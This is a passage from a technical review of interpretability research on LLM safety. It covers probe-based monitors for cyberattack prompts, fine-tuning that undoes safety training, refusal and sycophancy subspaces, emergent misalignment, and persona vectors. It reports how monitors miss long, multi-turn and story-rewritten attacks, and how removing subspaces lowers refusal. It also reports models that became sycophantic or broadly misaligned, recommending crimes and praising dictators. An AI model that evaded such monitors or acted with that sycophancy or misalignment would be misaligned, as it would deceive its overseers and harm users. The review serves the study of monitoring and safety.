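The last three are not linear probes because they include a small network. Unless otherwise noted in the table, training used no long prompts. All numbers are error rates in percent. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The researchers also used it to set thresholds on separate data.

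| Classifier | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks over several turns | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
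| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |

The two linear probes have the same direction, but one missed 99% of the long attacks and the other missed fewer than 2%. The direction was therefore still informative in long prompts, and the averaging had hidden the signal. However, the moving average also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, while rolling attention flagged 11%. Training on long prompts gave a similar weighted error to rolling attention but made training 22 times as expensive.

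To address the weakness that Wang and colleagues had found, the training data also included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a past breach worked. On new questions of this kind, the rolling attention probe raised false alarms 6.7% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary short prompts. The topic still influences the probe, but much less than trigger words influenced the probes in *False Sense of Security*.

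No classifier did well on every test. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the rolling attention probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested only inputs, so it is unclear whether the probes could catch a harmful reply while the model is writing it.

As with lies, when attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate is low. To reduce errors, the researchers used a probe that classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error estimates are very uncertain. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in the public versions of Gemini.

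## What safety behaviours share with each other and with mathematical skill

A probe for cyberattacks doesn't change the model, but a developer who alters a model to make it refuse more reliably needs to know what else will change. If refusal shares directions with mathematical skill, protecting one could damage the other. Changing refusal could also affect sycophancy, or the reverse, if those two share directions.

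### Fine-tuning on mathematics and on harm

Fine-tuning on harmful examples, and sometimes on harmless ones, can undo a model's safety training. To prevent this, defences such as SafeLoRA and SaLoRA use directions from the safety training to restrict how later training can change the weights. They assume that these directions form a "safety subspace" that useful skills don't depend on.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the base model's weights from the finished assistant's, split the difference into perpendicular directions, and ranked these by how much of the change each accounts for. They then fine-tuned the assistant on 20,000 maths problems, and separately on 4,000 harmful examples. From each new weight change, they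 kept only the part along the top-ranked directions.

As a control, they kept the part of the weight change along randomly chosen directions from the same list. This preserved about as much of the change, measured by its squared size, but often had less effect on behaviour. Each cell in the table gives the score before fine-tuning, with a random quarter of the directions, with the top quarter, and with the whole change. Accuracy is on GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini rated harm from 1 to 5.

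| Model | Maths accuracy after maths training | Harm after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13, 0.16, 0.21, 0.36 | 2.80, 3.11, 3.29, 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47, 0.50, 0.53, 0.61 | 1.55, 1.66, 1.80, 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61, 0.63, 0.64, 0.72 | 1.47, 1.55, 1.71, 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74, 0.75, 0.74, 0.81 | 1.30, 1.44, 1.56, 2.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24, 0.30 | 1.74, 1.91, 2.34, 3.41 |

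Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions that matter for safety matter equally for usefulness, because changes along them have large effects whatever the model is trained to do. Results from the two smallest models support this well. In the other three, the top directions clearly increased harm more than random ones did, but raised maths accuracy by at most 0.01 more. Selecting more directions made the difference in maths only slightly clearer. Fine-tuning also improved maths less in these models, so a difference is harder to detect.

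The researchers also fine-tuned the models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples, then removed the top directions from the weight change. Harm fell, but maths accuracy also fell, and faster than when they removed random directions. So a developer could not have used these directions to filter out the harmful part of the training. In two Qwen models, general knowledge and refusals of harmless requests barely changed, so a general breakdown of the model doesn't explain the results.

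### Measuring the overlap of two subspaces

To compare weight changes directly, Ponkshe and colleagues used a score called mode subspace overlap (MSO). For each of two matrices, it takes the fewest top-ranked directions that account for a chosen share $\eta$ of the matrix's squared size. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are these directions, and there are $k_V$ and $k_W$ of them, the score is

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}.$$

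The numerator adds the squared cosine similarities between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one. Random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected score of $\max(k_V, k_W)/d$, because on average a fraction $k/d$ of a random direction's squared length lies in any given $k$-dimensional subspace. With 20 and 50 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this baseline is 0.05.

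If safety had its own subspace, harmful fine-tuning should mostly undo the alignment training there, so the two weight changes should overlap strongly. They overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the maths and harmful changes overlapped even more. This greater overlap could partly reflect their shared starting point and training method, since the developers' alignment training also covered many other tasks. But when the researchers used their own safety fine-tuning instead of the developers' alignment training, the safety change still overlapped more with the maths change than with the harmful one.

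Ponkshe and colleagues also applied the overlap score to activations. They gave the models 5,000 maths problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, and recorded the activation of the last generated token. All three sets overlapped more than the random baseline. In some models, the maths problems overlapped more with a harmful set than the two harmful sets did with each other. They conclude that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs".

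### Why overlapping activations can still be separable

The overlap does not justify this conclusion. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. For both harmless and harmful prompts, $x$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation of $y$ is 0.5 for both, but its mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones.

Almost all of the squared size of both sets lies along $x$. With $\eta = 0.95$, the top subspace of each set is therefore the $x$ axis, and the MSO is 1, the highest possible score. Yet if $y$ follows a normal distribution within each set, a linear probe that reads only $y$ has

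$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.5^2}}\right) = \Phi(2.83) \approx 0.998.$$

Raising $\eta$ until the subspaces include $y$ would not reveal the difference either, because both subspaces would then be the whole plane and the MSO would still be 1.

The MSO compares the directions along which each set varies, whereas a probe relies on a direction that separates the sets. The paper also does not describe subtracting the average activation, so any large component common to all texts would increase the overlap.

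Maths problems and hate speech use such different words that even a classifier based on word counts could probably separate them. A probe that separates these prompts therefore wouldn't show that the model represents safety.

An appendix to the paper makes a narrower claim, which the paper's evidence supports better. It acknowledges that steering along a direction can control refusal in a particular model, but disputes that there is a stable, low-dimensional subspace that encodes only safety and that developers could edit without losing useful skills. The fine-tuning experiments show that the most prominent directions of alignment training are not such a subspace, at least in the smaller models. They don't rule out a direction that accounts for little of the weight change but matters only for safety.

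### Refusal categories and sycophancy

In June 2026, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues at Oxford compared safety behaviours with each other in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*). They used five categories of request that a model might refuse: harmful, copyright-related, sexual, deceptive and against policy. They gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and subtracted one last-token activation from the other. The two directions along which these differences vary most across a category's requests form that category's subspace.

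The researchers subtracted the average difference before looking for these directions. The usual refusal direction is itself an average difference, so it need not lie in any of the subspaces.

They measured overlap with principal angles. For two planes, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions that are perpendicular to that first pair. A floor and a wall share the line where they meet, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is 90°. If the columns of $B_1$ and $B_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two planes, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $B_1^\top B_2$. The overlap score is the average of the squared cosines:

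$$\text{overlap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos^2\theta_1 + \cos^2\theta_2\right).$$

It is 0.5 for the floor and the wall, and about 0.0005 for random planes in Llama-3-8B. (For two planes, it equals the MSO.)

Every category involves the same choice between complying and refusing, which could make the subspaces overlap even if they had nothing else in common. Sharma and colleagues pooled the differences from all categories, found the two directions most correlated with the model's preference for "REFUSE" over "COMPLY", and removed them. This reduced the average overlap from 0.83 to 0.67 in Llama-3-8B but hardly changed it in Gemma-2-9B (0.25 to 0.27) or Mistral-7B (0.30 to 0.33), so the categories seem to share more than this choice.

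Next, they removed one category's subspace from the model's activations and measured how the log-odds of refusing changed in every category. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B at the eighth layer from the output. The last column gives the first principal angle between the removed subspace and the decision subspace.

| Subspace removed | Harmful | Copyright | Deceptive | Sexual | Against policy | Angle |
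|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 57° |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 | 37° |
| Deceptive | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 | 75° |
| Sexual | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 | 80° |
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 | 49° |

The spillover is asymmetric. Removing the subspace for policy violations divides the odds of refusing harmful requests by about 800 (a log-odds change of −6.71), while removing the subspace for harmful requests barely affects refusals of policy violations (−0.21). The overlap between the two subspaces is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry.

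The numbers within each row of the table are similar, so removing a subspace has roughly the same effect whatever the request is about. This suggests that the subspaces differ mainly in how strongly they affect a general tendency to refuse, which is a simpler explanation than spillover between categories. Removing the subspace for harmful requests hardly affects refusal, even on harmful requests.

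Sharma and colleagues attribute the differences to decision coupling, meaning how close a category's subspace is to the decision subspace. The idea is plausible, but the results don't consistently support its prediction that a smaller angle should produce a larger effect. In Gemma, the subspace for deceptive requests has one of the largest angles and one of the strongest effects. In Mistral-7B, the same category has the smallest angle, 35°, but removing its subspace changes the log-odds by only about 0.5, while removing the subspace for sexual requests, at 56°, changes them by about 17. In the paper's appendix, larger angles often go with stronger effects for the larger models.

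Overlap was only weakly related to the size of the spillover, with correlations of 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B. The design may have weakened this relationship. The researchers removed the decision subspace before measuring overlap, but the interventions removed the original category subspaces, which may still contain part of the decision subspace. Some of the spillover could then pass through a component that the overlap score doesn't measure.

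The experiments on sycophancy gave similar results. In Gemma-2-9B, the subspaces for agreeing with false claims about mathematics and about science had an overlap of 0.84. Removing the mathematics subspace lowered the log-odds of sycophancy about science by 3.15, while removing the science subspace raised the log-odds of sycophancy about mathematics by 0.25. Removing random planes had far smaller effects, but this is a weak control because a random plane contains very little of an activation.

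Sharma and colleagues compared categories of refusal with each other and topics of sycophancy with each other. They did not measure the overlap between refusal and sycophancy, so their results can't show whether changing one would change the other.

### A shared direction for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads far beyond the examples a model was fine-tuned on. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. If different kinds of narrow training lead to broad misalignment through the same direction, many harmful behaviours may share that direction.

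In 2025, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on different harmful datasets and compared the resulting misalignment directions. Nadaf (2026) summarises their results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer reduced that model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. This transfer is stronger evidence of a shared direction than the cosine similarities, because it shows that the other models depend on that direction.

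However, the datasets in such comparisons are similar in form. Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations are all replies to a user who wants advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added code datasets. They also rewrote the medical advice and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences as code without changing the content.

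| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

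Low cosine similarities are weak evidence that misalignment directions differ between models, but an intervention supports the same conclusion. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction at one layer reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead increased them to 15.28%. If all forms of emergent misalignment shared one direction, both removals would have reduced misaligned answers.

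Li and colleagues see emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to the average for the training prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.08 for models that were only told to be evil. This suggests that fine-tuning does something other than switch on a general evil character.

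The similarity between advice datasets may extend to the components that produce the directions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked each version's attention heads by how much they moved activations towards that version's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. Replacing the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23%, 51% to 13% and 42% to 11%. Replacing random heads from the same layers had little effect. But the final test used only nine prompts, and the answers that defined all three directions came from the medical version, which may have made the versions look more alike. None of the three datasets contained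 code, so the experiment doesn't answer Li and colleagues' objection.

### Directions that exist before the harmful training

Nadaf looked for structure shared across domains in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same replies after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences between the resulting activations defined a four-dimensional subspace for each domain (medicine, finance, sports and code). The average overlap between domains was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces, and code's subspace also overlapped well with the others.

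Some of this overlap is expected because every domain used the same contrast between a reckless and a cautious speaker. A contrast between formal and casual style produced an even higher overlap of 0.80. Nadaf's interventions are more informative than the overlap. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

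The model without these directions also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's general ability to represent a bad character, rather than a specific cause of broad misalignment. The intervention removed about a third of the misalignment when applied only after fine-tuning. The model may produce the rest in other ways, or the intervention may be weaker at that stage.

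Removing the same subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). Directions that matter in activations may therefore play no special role in weight updates. This is another reason not to infer from Ponkshe and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments that safety lacks a direction in the activations.

Some of the evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal cause may also depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples were enough to undo the misalignment, but then traced most of this rapid recovery to differences in reply length. The paper concludes that there is only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment.

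### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. The method applies the difference of means to character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Developers can use the resulting vector to monitor the trait or steer a model away from it.

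According to Nadaf's summary, the vectors predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour and could steer that behaviour in both directions. Chen and colleagues cautioned that much of the success at monitoring came from distinguishing types of prompt, and that the correlations were weaker within a single type. They also noted that negative traits tended to shift together, so a change along the vector for evil may not be specific to evil.

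A single direction describes some traits much better than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared how strongly system prompts expressed a trait with the score along that trait's vector. A linear fit explained 73% to 90% of the variation for traits such as empathy and toxicity, about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. On Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophancy datasets, unlike deception datasets, fell into two clusters. Probes worked well within a cluster but transferred poorly to the other.

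Negative traits do not always rise and fall together. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona directions to compare two kinds of training data for each of seven false facts. One kind scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, on dishonesty for four and on manipulativeness for three. The other scored higher on evil for three facts and on callousness for three.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a related direction, which they call the "toxic persona" feature. It responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and it steered the original model towards misalignment more effectively than any other feature in the autoencoder. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested similar features in four open-weight models.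 Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could also return misaligned models almost to their original rate. These results show that one direction can control many harmful behaviours at once, though harmful fine-tuning may not always work through it.

Vectors for ordinary personality traits can also affect safety. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports average cosine similarities of only about 0.08 to 0.09 between the vectors for five broad traits, such as conscientiousness and neuroticism. But in one model, the conscientiousness vector pointed away from the refusal direction and the neuroticism vector pointed towards it, so making a model more conscientious could make it less likely to refuse. Side effects between traits can be modest. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards nervousness changed carelessness by 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

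Two vectors can also have similar effects when their cosine similarity is low. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were not designed to reduce sycophancy. The best of them reduced it 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. Nadaf describes a similar result from pretraining: persona vectors from an early checkpoint could steer the finished model, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3.

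## Measuring overlap between capabilities with probes

Developers need a better measure than cosine similarity to tell how much two capabilities overlap inside a model. The right measure depends on what they mean by "overlap".

| What overlap could mean | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Activations contain the same readable information about both capabilities | Train a probe on one and test it on the other, or erase what it reads and train a new probe for the other |
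| One direction carries that information | Compare the directions of the two probes |
| The same components compute both | Find the components that each one needs and compare them |
| Changing one capability changes the other | Intervene on one, or train it further, and test the other |

Overlap between directions doesn't guarantee overlap between components, or vice versa, because separate components can write to the same direction and the same components can write to different ones. Probes can't read a skill itself, so the capability probes in the procedure below predict whether the model will answer a question correctly.

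### Transfer matrices

In a transfer matrix, each row stands for a training task, each column for a test task, and each cell gives the AUROC of the row's probe on the column's data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* contains a transfer matrix for 25 tasks. Its probes predict whether an activation from the model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. On their own tasks, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B. On other tasks, they averaged 0.66 and 0.63, and 587 of these 600 cells were above 0.5 in each model.

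Probes transferred better between tasks of the same type, such as two logic tasks, than between tasks of different types (0.71 against 0.65 in Llama, 0.67 against 0.62 in Qwen). The researchers shuffled the type labels among the tasks 100,000 times, and no shuffle gave as large a difference. In Llama, arithmetic probes reached only 0.55 to 0.60 on other types, while transfer among the non-arithmetic types ranged from 0.62 to 0.75. The researchers suggest this is because arithmetic needs more steps of computation. But the three arithmetic tasks are also the only ones with numeric answers, so the gap could come from the answer format, which the shuffle test cannot rule out.

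A raw AUROC is also hard to compare across columns. In Qwen, the probe for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, reached only 0.64 on its own task, while the probe for geometric shapes reached 0.93. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.60 would be doing nearly as well as possible on StrategyQA but badly on shapes. Dividing by the target's own result corrects for this:

$$\text{relative transfer} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{A \to B} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{B \to B} - 0.5}.$$

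The transferred probe would keep 71% of the available signal on StrategyQA and 23% on shapes.

### Why ordinary cosine similarity misleads

Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 3 \times (-3)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = -0.8,$$

which suggests that they read nearly opposite things. But the first number contributes 100 to the variance of each probe's scores and the second contributes only 9, so the two probes mostly agree. Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes this into account by weighting the comparison with the covariance matrix $T$ of the data:

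$$\mathrm{MCS}(u, v) = \frac{u^\top T v}{\sqrt{u^\top T u}\,\sqrt{v^\top T v}} = \frac{100 - 9}{100 + 9} \approx 0.83.$$

This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data. Ordinary cosine similarity can also overstate overlap. For example, the probes (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their scores on the same data are uncorrelated.

Real activations also vary mostly along a small share of their dimensions. In Ying and colleagues' work on truth, the data effectively varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Ordinary cosine similarity gives the remaining dimensions full weight, although they hardly affect any probe's score. Across pairs of truth datasets, it explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while the Mahalanobis version explained 98%. Ying and colleagues make the same criticism of Azizian and colleagues' nearly perpendicular correctness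 probes, whose ordinary cosine similarities correlated with transfer at only 0.59.

The Mahalanobis version also removes an objection that Yao and colleagues raised to comparing angles. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix and adjust the probes to keep their readings, $u^\top T v$ stays the same. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* shows why this matters. The paper proves that if two models give the same output scores on every input, then under certain conditions an invertible linear map connects their last-layer activations. Two models that behave identically could therefore have different angles between their arithmetic and code probes, but the correlation between those probes' scores would be the same. (In practice, the usual penalty on a probe's weights depends on the coordinates, so newly fitted probes may still differ a little.)

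The measure is still unsuitable for steering vectors, which are displacements rather than probes. The coordinate-free comparison for displacements uses the inverse of $T$, but it doesn't account for how later layers respond. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether ordinary cosine similarity predicts how well function vectors transfer between prompt templates for the same task. The task explained 40% to 58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and adding cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. In each model, thousands of pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.80 but a transfer accuracy below 0.40.

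### From similarity to AUROC

In June 2026, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explained why the measure predicts transfer so well. Let $w$ be a probe trained on task A, and test it on task B, which has equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Let $\delta$ be B's difference of means and $S$ the average covariance within its two classes. Each class mean lies $\delta/2$ from the overall mean, so the covariance of all the data is

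$$T = S + \tfrac{1}{4}\delta\delta^\top.$$

The probe's signal-to-noise ratio on B is the gap between its average scores divided by their spread within the classes:

$$s = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top S w}}.$$

No probe can exceed the value $z = \sqrt{\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta}$, the Fisher distance, which the Fisher discriminant $w_B = S^{-1}\delta$ attains. If we scale $w$ so that $w^\top S w = 1$, then $w \cdot \delta = s$, and the three parts of the similarity are

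$$w^\top T w_B = s\left(1 + \tfrac{z^2}{4}\right), \qquad w^\top T w = 1 + \tfrac{s^2}{4}, \qquad w_B^\top T w_B = z^2\left(1 + \tfrac{z^2}{4}\right).$$

Dividing the first by the square roots of the other two gives

$$\mathrm{MCS}(w, w_B) = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1 + z^2/4}{1 + s^2/4}}.$$

If scores are normally distributed within each class, the earlier AUROC formula becomes $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 and a Fisher distance of 20, the similarity is $0.1 \times \sqrt{101/2} \approx 0.71$ and the AUROC is $\Phi(1.41) \approx 0.92$.

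Both quantities level off at similar rates as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. Its slope near the middle is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.564. The table uses a Fisher distance of 20.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Mahalanobis cosine similarity | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
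| 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Ying and colleagues tested the relation on 24 datasets covering truth, the gender of authors or people in a text, and standard language tasks such as sentiment and topic. They used three models and tested four layers of Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line explains, for five of the eight conditions.

| Condition | Mahalanobis | Ordinary cosine |
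|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Gender, same model and layer | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Standard language tasks, same model and layer | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Truth, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The Mahalanobis version explained at least 93% in every condition. A simpler version that used the variance of each activation value but ignored correlations between values explained 0.2% on the standard language tasks, so rescaling each value separately is not enough.

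The straight line breaks down in four situations:

- **The covariance comes from within the classes.** With $S$ in place of $T$, the similarity becomes $s/z$, and AUROC follows an S-shaped curve. On the truth data, $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to 0.83.
- **The reference is not close to the Fisher discriminant.** With a difference of means as the reference, $R^2$ was 0.79.
- **The Fisher distance is small.** Each task then has its own slope. In simulations with distances from 0.1 to 2, a single line explained 67%.
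- **The classes are very unequal.** The line gets steeper as positive examples become rarer. A simulation that mixed datasets with 50% to 0.4% positives gave 0.84. This matters for monitoring, where the behaviour of interest is usually rare.

The Fisher distances in the experiments were all above 20 and mostly in the hundreds, but they probably overstate how separate the classes are. Ying and colleagues estimated them from fewer examples than an activation has dimensions, so some direction will separate the training examples almost perfectly by chance. A signal-to-noise ratio of only 5.3 would give an AUROC of 0.9999 on new data.

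When the estimated distance is this large, the reference probe's scores on its training examples are practically the same as the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity is then almost the same as the correlation between the first probe's scores and the labels, so its close link to AUROC is less surprising. Computing it also requires labelled examples of the target task, which a researcher could use to measure the AUROC directly. A high similarity therefore explains good transfer but isn't independent evidence of overlap. The measure can still show which claims based on ordinary cosine similarity to distrust.

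### A procedure for arithmetic, code and refusal

To measure how far arithmetic, programming and refusal overlap in one model, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. **Define the labels.** For arithmetic and code, the label is whether the model answers correctly. For refusal, it is whether the model declines. Questions that the model declines because it doesn't know the answer belong in neither set, since they would build a link between failure and refusal into the data.

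2. **Match topic and format.** The same calculation can appear as an expression, a word problem and a short program whose output the model has to state, always with the same answer format. Some programs should involve no calculation, such as reversing a list, because otherwise arithmetic is part of the programming task. The refusal set needs harmful and harmless requests about both calculations and programs, with similar phrasing.

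3. **Match difficulty.** Another model's success rate on each question gives a measure of general difficulty. Correct and incorrect answers should be equally common at each level of it, or a probe could transfer by recognising long or unusual questions. A text-only classifier trained and tested on the same sets shows how much transfer the wording alone allows.

4. **Use one layer and one token position, then repeat at other layers.** *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared probes for the same property at different layers. Those from early layers were nearly perpendicular to those from late layers, and each group predicted poorly on the other's activations. A comparison between an arithmetic probe from layer 10 and a code probe from layer 40 could therefore find no overlap even if both capabilities used the same directions at every layer.

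5. **Find the ceiling.** Refitting the arithmetic probe on different samples of arithmetic questions shows how similar two probes for the same capability are. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*, the least similar pair among five refits had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, although any two refits shared three-quarters of their training questions. For differences of means the figure was 0.99. A cosine similarity of 0.7 between two capabilities' probes may thus be close to the most that the method could find.

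6. **Find the floor.** Random directions, and probes trained on shuffled labels, show what similarity and AUROC arise without any overlap. The floor for Mahalanobis cosine similarity is higher than for the ordinary version. If 100 directions carried all the variance in equal shares, two random probes would typically have a similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary cosine in 8,192 dimensions.

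7. **Fill in the transfer matrix.** Each cell needs the AUROC, the relative transfer and the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, computed with the covariance of the test task. The matrix need not be symmetric, because the arithmetic and code activations vary in different ways.

8. **Train a joint probe.** After training on arithmetic and code together, the researcher tests it on both and on a skill it has not seen, such as logic puzzles.

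9. **Erase one capability's signal and probe the other.** This means fitting LEACE on arithmetic, applying it to the code activations and testing both the old code probe and a new one. The old probe shows whether it relied on the erased information, and the new one whether any other information remains. Erasing the direction for an arbitrary label serves as a control.

10. **Intervene.** The researcher removes or adds each capability's difference of means and measures accuracy on arithmetic and code, the refusal rate, and the change in the model's predictions on neutral text. Comparing interventions that change neutral text equally keeps general damage from passing for overlap.

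### What each result would show

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Transfer is near the ceiling in both directions, and no new code probe works after erasing arithmetic | Success at both is readable from the same linear information at this layer |
| Transfer is near the ceiling, but a new code probe still works after the erasure | They share some information, and the activations also contain more about code |
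| Transfer is near the floor, but the joint probe also works on the unseen skill | The separate probes missed a direction that several skills share |
| Transfer is near the floor, and the joint probe works only on its training skills | The joint probe probably adds up separate directions |
| AUROC is reliably below 0.5 | The probe reads something relevant to both, but with the opposite sign |
| Changing the arithmetic direction changes both accuracies more than the controls do | The two capabilities depend on something this direction affects |
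| It changes arithmetic but not code | At this layer and strength, arithmetic can change without code |
| It changes neither | Nothing about whether the capabilities overlap in use |

The most common result may well be that removing a direction that predicts success doesn't change the model's accuracy, because the direction may only reflect how hard the question is. Removing a direction found on arithmetic questions is therefore evidence about code only if it changes accuracy on arithmetic.

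Probes can also transfer well between arithmetic and code when the two skills are separate. If the model has a general confidence signal, one probe could use it to predict success at both, but damaging the model's arithmetic might still leave its coding intact.

For refusal, the most useful result is low transfer combined with an intervention that changes the refusal rate but not the accuracy on either skill. A developer could then adjust refusal at that layer, within the strengths tested, without much risk to either skill. Fine-tuning the model to refuse more often could still harm the skills, because it changes weights that refusal and both skills may share.

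### Shared circuits

A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to perform one task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as matching a verb to its subject, and five tested its use, such as recalling a capital city. The researchers estimated how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs affected the answer, then kept the fewest connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. They replaced the values of all other connections with values from a prompt that had a different answer.

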